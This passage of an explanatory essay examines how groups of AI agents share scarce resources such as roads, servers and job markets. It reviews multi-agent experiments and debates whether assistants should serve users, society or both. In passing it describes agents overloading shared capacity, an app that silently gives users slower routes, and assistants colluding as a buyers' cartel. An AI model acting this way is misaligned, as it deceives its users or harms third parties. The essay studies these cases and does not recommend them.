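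In the simplest group, each agent used a weighted coin toss to decide whether to request the resource, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. More sophisticated groups combined different models, adjusted to their results and, in one version, sorted themselves into factions. When the resource could serve fewer than four of the seven agents, the coin-tossing group caused the least overload. When it could serve four or more, the most sophisticated groups did best, and their overload fell almost to zero.

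Much of this crossover may arise because the agents in factions make about the same number of requests whatever the capacity. Even with plenty of room, they made only three or four a round. If they made about as many when capacity was scarce, they would overload a resource with room for two and never fill one with room for six. The odds in the coin tosses depend on capacity, so by the binomial formula, coin tossing overloads the resource in 32 percent of rounds with room for two and 36 percent with room for five.

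Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software. But the agents that chose by coin toss did well because their designer set the odds from the true capacity, which the other agents never learned. The comparison shows that random choice with odds matched to capacity is hard to beat when a resource is scarce, but not that a weaker language model would do better than a stronger one.

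### Agents that gain by taking more

In other games, an agent really does gain by taking more, and correcting its mistakes would not help the group. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each provided a different service, such as images or code, and could request between 2 and 8 units a round. If requests totaled more than 20 units, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)².

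If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If one of them requests 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8. If all five request 8, each gets only 2, but an agent that went back to 4 would get 1.2. Although the rule reduces the total amount supplied when there is an overload, each agent still gets the most by requesting 8, whatever the others do.

Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of instructions: put the agent's own results first, put avoiding overload first, or pursue both goals without ranking them. The agents made more moderate requests under the last two, but they overloaded the server under all three. Selfishness doesn't fully explain the overload when avoiding it is the main goal. To avoid it, each agent would also have to guess how much the others will request.

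Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied what happens as users choose between selfish and public-spirited agents. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be selfish in some strategies and to serve the group in others. The same models turned the strategies into code, so groups of up to 256 agents could play without calling a model at every move.

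In the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions double, and the whole group shares them equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units, and if nobody does, each has one. In a group of four, a contributed unit returns half a unit to the player who gave it. In a group of 64, it returns 0.03 units, so the player does much better by keeping it.

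In the collective risk game, the group receives a benefit only if at least half the players contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows if they don't take too much. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and instructions of users who earn more. Welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying was as follows, where 0 percent is the worst possible total and 100 percent is the best.

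| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at least four fifths of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups did better, probably because some happened to contain only cooperative agents and earned enough for others to copy them. The numbers depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, but larger groups were riskier at every strength tested.

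Telling an agent to serve the group did not always produce the best result either. In the common pool game, groups of 64 that used only Gemini's public-spirited strategies reached about half the possible welfare. In the collective risk game, public-spirited agents often contributed more than the group needed.

Giving agents different random numbers would not solve these problems, because the agents are not all making the same mistake. Reducing selfish overuse requires changing what an agent gains from it, for example by charging for each unit or cutting only the largest requests. Correlated errors are easier to fix in one respect, because users would want their own agents to stop making them.

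### From two options to real assistants

The games all leave out much of what a real assistant would know and do. The road agents had only two choices and a history of travel times. A real assistant would probably check a navigation app with live traffic data before choosing a road, and might never have to guess what thousands of copies of itself will do.

Real users also differ in where they are going, when they leave and what they have asked for. These differences might spread out their choices, as the random numbers did for Sol. But the 50 road agents crowded together despite having different personal histories, and Haiku did not use its number. The road experiment also did not test groups that mixed models from several companies under the same message, as a city would have. Its instructions to consider other drivers' reactions may also have encouraged the agents to outguess each other.

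Results for one model are a poor guide to how another will behave, and even the same model can behave differently between tests. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated one server test with identical instructions, the share of Luna's requests that went to server A without a success record ranged from 27 to 52 percent. A company would therefore need to retest its assistants in groups whenever it changed the model or the messages they receive.

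Automated demand has already overwhelmed shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention programs that gather training data for language models and have knocked small code-hosting websites offline by downloading too much at once. Each program's operator gained by collecting more data, so the outages seem to result from programs serving their own operators well at the expense of other users. But such programs need not use a language model to make decisions, so the outages don't show how AI assistants would handle shared capacity.

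## Whom an assistant should serve: the user, the collective or both

A program may be doing what its operator wants even when it downloads so many pages at once that a small website goes offline. A navigation app may likewise be doing what its user wants when it finds a shortcut past a school. Whether such software is working well depends on whose goals it should advance.

### Direct and social alignment

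*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of AI alignment. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are the system's effects on people other than its operator.

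In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep people on the site. It succeeds, but also makes politics more polarized. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he set left out something he cares about. If he finds out and changes nothing, only social alignment has failed.

Some drivers would spend another minute on the highway to keep their car away from a school, and a navigation app that counts only minutes serves them badly. Asking drivers what they want would fix that, but it would not change the routes of those who only want to arrive sooner. Changing those routes would take something else, such as a law, a price or a social norm.

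Korinek and Balwit's standard for social alignment is the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, so some externalities can remain. Economists describe this balance with a *social welfare function*, a rule that scores each outcome for society as a whole. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare, while a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

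In the Braess example with 4,000 drivers, letting 500 of them use the link slightly shortens the average trip but makes everyone else's trip longer than it would be without the link. A planner who wants to minimize total travel time would therefore let those 500 drivers use the link, while one who wants to minimize the longest trip would close it. Designing an app to minimize total travel time thus means taking a position on a moral question.

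"Operator" is also ambiguous. Korinek and Balwit use it for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, but a company builds a navigation app and a driver uses it, and their interests can differ. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) separates the two, treating alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant is misaligned if it favors one of them too much at the expense of another.

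An app that sends its user past the school favors the user over society, while one that secretly lengthens a trip to reduce congestion on a highway may do the reverse. The theoretical fleet of self-driving cars that makes traffic unpredictable to keep its customers would favor its developer over both. On this view, making an app more considerate of others can also make it misaligned if it burdens its users too much.

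### What developers tell general assistants

Companies that make general AI assistants publish documents about how their models should behave, including toward people other than the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude. Claude acts on behalf of Anthropic, the businesses that build products with it, and users, but it should also give weight to the interests of third parties. The document compares Claude to a building contractor, who follows the client's wishes but won't break safety codes that protect other people.

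The comparison with a contractor helps most where a rule already exists. A contractor can look up the building code, but there is usually no rule limiting how many cars a routing app may send down a side street.

Askell and colleagues also list factors for judging how much a possible harm matters, such as its probability, its severity, the number of people it affects and how much difference Claude's help makes. On Pigou's roads, sending one more driver down the busy road can delay 750 people by only a few seconds each. Askell and colleagues leave it to judgment how to weigh the number of people affected against the low severity of the harm.

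Two other passages come closer to discussing harms that appear only in aggregate. In one, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, because Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices." Their examples are about rare bad actors. They think it is fine to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, since most people who ask are curious or want to be safe, but that some requests are too risky to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

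On a road, the harms from separate answers interact, whereas in those examples they only add up. If 1,000 drivers with no bad intentions ask for the fastest route, each answer is nearly harmless until the other drivers receive it too.

The exercise also looks for the best response to a given message, but on Pigou's roads no single response is best, because the optimum has half the drivers on each road. To achieve that split, an assistant would have to give different answers to identical requests, and it would need a fair way to decide who gets which answer.

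The second passage concerns public opinion. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, so Askell and colleagues want it to avoid making everyone's views more alike. This harm appears only in aggregate, and the same reasoning would apply to an assistant that recommends one quiet beach to everybody. Their section on avoiding harm includes no such example.

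OpenAI gives its models less responsibility for society as a whole. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, updated August 2026) is to prevent "serious harm to users or others." A delay of a few seconds is not serious for any one driver, so whether this goal covers congestion depends on whether small harms to many people add up to a serious one. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, and the models instead follow a chain of command. An assistant built this way would not decide on its own to spread drivers over several roads, though a company could instruct it to.

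### The case for serving the user

People rely on an assistant because they can't easily check its work. A driver in an unfamiliar city can't tell whether the recommended route is the fastest, just as a patient can't tell whether a prescription is the best one. The law makes lawyers, trustees and others in such relationships *fiduciaries*, who must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own.

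Some scholars want to extend these duties to technology. Balkin (2016) argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* that online companies should owe special duties to the people whose personal data they hold. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) similarly proposed in *AI Loyalty* that designers make AI systems loyal to their users and open about conflicts of interest. Khan and Pozen (2019) objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users.

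Most of this literature is about companies that favor themselves, so it applies less clearly to an app that favors other drivers. But a user can't easily tell the two apart. Someone who knows that the app sometimes recommends a slower route for the good of the city has to take the company's word that this was the reason for a particular detour. A method for diverting drivers from a crowded highway could also send them past a shop that pays the company for the traffic.

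Another argument is that a company has no mandate to trade one person's time for another's. Suppose an app adds two minutes to Ana's trip so that 100 other drivers save two seconds each. Total travel time falls by 80 seconds. A city makes trades like this whenever it sets the timing of a traffic light, but voters can replace the city's leaders and courts can review their decisions. Ana has no comparable way to challenge the company.

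People who take this view can argue that tolls and road rules are the right remedy for congestion, because these apply to everyone, including drivers without an app, and let the assistant keep serving its user. Under a toll, the app reports that one route is ten minutes faster and costs $5 more, and the driver chooses. Tolls also take account of how urgent each trip is, which the company doesn't know. An app with a social weight would divert someone rushing to a hospital as readily as someone out for a drive, unless it asked them, whereas a toll lets people in a hurry pay to save time.

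Even human fiduciaries have limits on their loyalty. A lawyer, for example, must not lie to a court for a client. The view that an assistant should be loyal to its user is therefore compatible with strict rules about which roads an app may use, provided that someone other than the app's company makes the rules.

### The case for serving everyone

Tolls and rules are often not in place. They can take years to introduce, as New York's congestion charge did, or fail in court, as Leonia's street closures did. Leaving the problem to governments can therefore leave it unsolved until they act.

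Korinek and Balwit use surveillance to explain this kind of delay. When watching someone took a lot of labor, governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. Such laws became necessary once AI reduced that labor. Similarly, towns had less need for a rule against mass through traffic on residential streets when few outsiders knew the shortcuts, before apps could show them to every driver.

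Supporters of collective-aligned routing also argue that a company guiding many drivers is already managing traffic. Recommending each driver's fastest route has predictable effects on the roads, and a company that knows about these effects can't avoid responsibility by ignoring them. Arora and Kreidieh compare roads with air travel and the internet, where someone manages the traffic as a system, and note that ground transportation has never had a control tower. Navigation companies may come closest to filling that role.

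Users are also part of the collective, and the conflict between the two comes partly from judging an app's loyalty one trip at a time. On Pigou's roads, users who took turns on the slow road would all have shorter trips on average than if the app always gave each of them the fastest route. An app that served its users' interests over a whole year would therefore rotate them, if everyone reliably took part.

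This argument works best for people who make similar trips. In Hoffmann and colleagues' model of Barcelona, some travelers would lose over the year even if they took turns, and belonging to the collective does not compensate them for that loss.

### Serving the user within limits

An app could work for its user within some limits. The most modest version considers other people only when two routes are nearly tied, as Google's did. If the app diverts drivers on Pigou's roads only as long as the slow road takes at most two minutes longer, it can divert one driver in 30, which gives 13 percent of the possible time saving. A detour limit of 1.25 saves far more time overall, but the diverted drivers give up more time.

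The number of minutes in the limit therefore determines how much the app favors the user or the collective. A company that says it serves both tells its users little unless it publishes that number.

Disclosure lets users judge the limit for themselves. An app could label a route as one minute slower but better for traffic, and show the fastest route beside it. It could go further and divert only people who have opted in. This is the easiest approach to defend to users, but the volunteers bear all the delay, while Arora and Kreidieh stress that the benefits of their test reached people who didn't use the app.

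A public authority could also set the limits. It might ban through traffic near schools at certain hours, or cap how many minutes an app may add to a trip. This option is closest to the example of the contractor who follows safety codes, and it answers the objection that a company has no mandate. But it needs an authority with good data and the will to act, and supporters of collective-aligned routing say such an authority is often missing.

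Korinek and Balwit argue for placing some norms directly on AI systems as well as on the companies that run them, partly because software can be easier to check than people. For example, bias is easier to establish in a lending algorithm than it was in the decisions of individual loan officers. Similarly, an inspector could send a routing app 1,000 test requests and count how many of the routes pass a school, but could not ask every taxi driver in a city which shortcuts they take.

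They also propose impact assessments for AI projects with broad effects on society, modeled on the environmental assessments that government agencies routinely conduct before building a highway. Like a new highway, a change to a popular app's routing can move traffic from one neighborhood to another, so a similar assessment beforehand seems reasonable.

### Would a considerate app lose its users?

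If two apps compete and one sometimes recommends a slower route, drivers have a reason to choose the other. Suppose everyone on Pigou's roads uses an app that rotates its users, so each takes the slow road equally often. A driver who switches to a rival app that always recommends the fastest route can then take the fast road every day.

| Share of drivers the app diverts each day | Average trip with the considerate app | Trip with the selfish rival | Gain from switching | Share of the possible saving |
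|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.6 min | 54 min | 0.6 min | 36% |
| 20% | 50.4 min | 48 min | 2.4 min | 64% |
| 50% | 45 min | 30 min | 15 min | 100% |

Switching apps always saves a driver time, however many others have already switched, because the fast road stays quicker as long as anyone takes the slow one. Once everyone has switched, all trips take an hour again, even though each driver made a sensible choice of app.

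But drivers gain little by switching apps when their current app delays them only slightly. A driver who leaves the app that diverts 10 percent of its users saves only 36 seconds a trip. A scheme like Google's would probably delay its users even less. If an app changed 2 percent of trips and made each of those a minute longer, its users' trips would average 1.2 seconds longer than those of a rival's users. People are more likely to choose an app for its maps, or because it came with the phone, than to save so little time.

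Damage to an assistant's reputation may be a bigger threat to it than the time its users lose. Drivers may remember the one morning when a passenger's phone showed a faster route, rather than their average delay, and a rival could advertise that it never sends anyone the long way. Competition therefore probably lets an assistant choose the route that is better for traffic overall when two routes are nearly tied, but not give full weight to the delays its users cause others. On Pigou's roads, a driver could save 15 minutes a trip by leaving an assistant that gave those delays full weight.

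A rule that binds every company would stop rivals from offering the selfish route. The French ban on favoring the mass use of secondary roads has this advantage because it applies to digital travel services in general. Even without a rule, a large company has some reason to spread its users across different routes, because many of the drivers those users would delay are also its customers.

### Consent to a delay of seconds

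Arora and Kreidieh describe Google's ten-city test without mentioning notice, consent or an opt-out. One defense is that the delay was too small to need permission. A forecast for a half-hour trip can easily be wrong by a minute, so an app that picks the second of two nearly equal routes may not delay its user at all. Apps also weigh factors users never asked about, such as road size, without anyone demanding consent.

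This defense is good for a single trip but weaker for a whole city. If an app guides a million trips a day and adds 30 seconds to 2 percent of them, drivers lose a total of about 167 hours a day. Anyone who justifies a scheme by adding up the seconds it saves has to count the seconds it adds as well. A small average delay can also hide unfairness if the same commuters take the detour every morning.

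A driver who asks for the fastest route and silently gets another is left with a false belief, even if the other route takes only ten seconds longer. Askell and colleagues set a strict standard of honesty for Claude, which may decline part of a task but must not deliver a worse result while implying that this is its best. By that standard, an assistant could recommend the considerate route only if it made the reason fairly clear.

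A company could do this without a consent form before every trip by explaining the policy once, letting users turn it off, and labeling any route that takes noticeably longer than the fastest. Some people would turn it off, but even the low compliance seen in Enschede would help on Pigou's roads.

The consent of people outside the car matters too. The residents of Baxter Street never agreed to the traffic that user-aligned routing brought them. If a company needs permission to delay a driver by ten seconds, it is hard to see why it doesn't need residents' permission to send hundreds of cars past their bedrooms. One reply is that drivers have a legal right to use a public street, while residents have no right to an empty one. That is a fair answer to a resident who wants to ban a single car, but it is less convincing when a company organizes the traffic, because drivers gained that right as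 individuals, at a time when nobody could send them all down the same street at once.

### Whose interests count

"The collective" sounds like one party, but its members want different things. Suppose a city must choose among keeping traffic on the main road, spreading it over side streets and charging a toll. Three groups of equal size might rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
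|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Spread | Main road | Toll |
| People living on the main road | Toll | Spread | Main road |
| People living on side streets | Main road | Toll | Spread |

When people vote on two options at a time, spreading the traffic beats keeping it on the main road, because the commuters and the main-road residents favor spreading it. Keeping it on the main road beats the toll, but the toll beats spreading it. Every option loses to another, so majority voting gives an app no consistent ranking to follow.

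Condorcet noticed in 1785 that voting can produce circular group preferences. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 result that no method of combining individual preferences reliably gives a complete and rational ranking for society, except letting one person dictate it. They conclude that an AI system can follow only a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which nearly everyone agrees.

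That partial ranking still covers many traffic cases. Hardly anyone thinks an app should send lorries over a weak bridge or cars down a flight of steps. But people disagree about how many minutes of commuters' time a quiet street is worth, and a company that picks a number and builds it into its app has settled a political dispute by itself. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfect altruist who runs an AI system becomes a dictator if they are wrong about what society wants.

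They also observe that small groups agree more easily than large ones. Leonia's council could agree to keep outsiders off the borough's streets because the outsiders had no vote. The policy might have counted as socially aligned within Leonia even though it pushed traffic into Englewood. For most road disputes, the right collective is probably a region large enough to include both through drivers and residents.

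An app need not wait for a regional authority to settle the matter before taking residents into account. Minimizing travel time alone is itself a choice to give residents no weight, which few people would defend if asked directly. A cautious company could avoid residential streets when another route is nearly as fast, publish that policy, and leave larger trade-offs to governments.

### If others do not follow

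A company might doubt that its own restraint would achieve anything if other apps and drivers don't change their behavior. On Pigou's roads, the effect depends on the amount of traffic. Diverting a few drivers helps when everyone is on the second road, but in heavier traffic other drivers replace them, and the restraint achieves nothing. In Brown's three-road example, it made the average trip longer.

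A company can test whether other drivers fill the space left when it diverts cars from a road. Google's test raised speeds on the targeted roads in ten cities without other companies taking part, so other drivers did not fill all of that space, at least over single days. Induced demand might still erode some of the gain in a permanent scheme.

An app's share of the traffic also matters. One driver who accepts a slower route has no visible effect on a city, but an app with a large share can produce a visible improvement, which a government could then extend to everyone. Arora and Kreidieh present their test as a blueprint for this kind of step-by-step experiment. If a company finds that its restraint has no effect, it should stop asking users to give up time, since nobody benefits.

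### Assistants that book, bid or buy

General assistants can also reserve tables, bid in auctions and shop for their users, and some of these tasks create the same problem as traffic. Suppose three restaurants have 40 tables each, and 40 people have assistants that book a table at all three and cancel two at the last moment. Each user can wait until then to choose a restaurant, but the assistants hold all 120 tables, so nobody else can book one, and 80 end up empty.

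Unneeded restaurant bookings are easier to fix than traffic because restaurants own the tables and lose money on empty ones. They can charge a deposit, which works like a toll. Assistants can then go on serving their users and will stop making bookings they don't need. An assistant has less reason to protect a resource on its own initiative if the resource has an owner who can set a price.

If an assistant's bid at an auction makes a rival buyer pay $100 more for a piano, the seller receives the $100, whereas nobody receives the minutes that drivers lose on a crowded road. Economists call the auction effect a *pecuniary externality* because it works through prices. An assistant that held back its bid to be kind to the other buyer would mostly be taking money from the seller. Korinek and Balwit note that society accepts competition between companies, even though one gains at the other's expense,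 as long as it benefits consumers and stays within the law.

Coordination can therefore help on roads but be harmful in markets. Navigation apps that coordinated to spread drivers out could shorten everyone's trips, but buying assistants that agreed not to bid against each other would act like a buyers' cartel, which competition law generally forbids. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests, which seems about right for most purchases. Price effects can still do serious harm. Korinek and Balwit give the example of AI that lowers wages by displacing workers, but the remedies they discuss are taxes and payments to those workers, rather than assistants that bargain less hard.

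The hardest cases are those in which the shared resource has neither a price nor an owner. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs, and their assistants raise the number of applications each person sends from 5 to 50. Employers now receive 5,000 applications instead of 500, but still only 20 people get jobs. Anyone who sends only 5 while the others send 50 is at a disadvantage. As on Pigou's roads, each assistant is right to send more applications for its user, but the users as a group gain little.

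An assistant helping with job applications would have much less to go on than a navigation app does. Traffic researchers can estimate the delay that one more car causes, and a city can toll the road or close it. Nobody has a similar formula for the harm done by one more application, and some extra applications may lead to better matches between people and jobs. Each employer can limit the applications it accepts, but no public body manages the attention of all employers the way a transportation department manages roads. An assistant that limited its user's applications would be guessing at the size of the harm, and a wrong guess would hurt the user.
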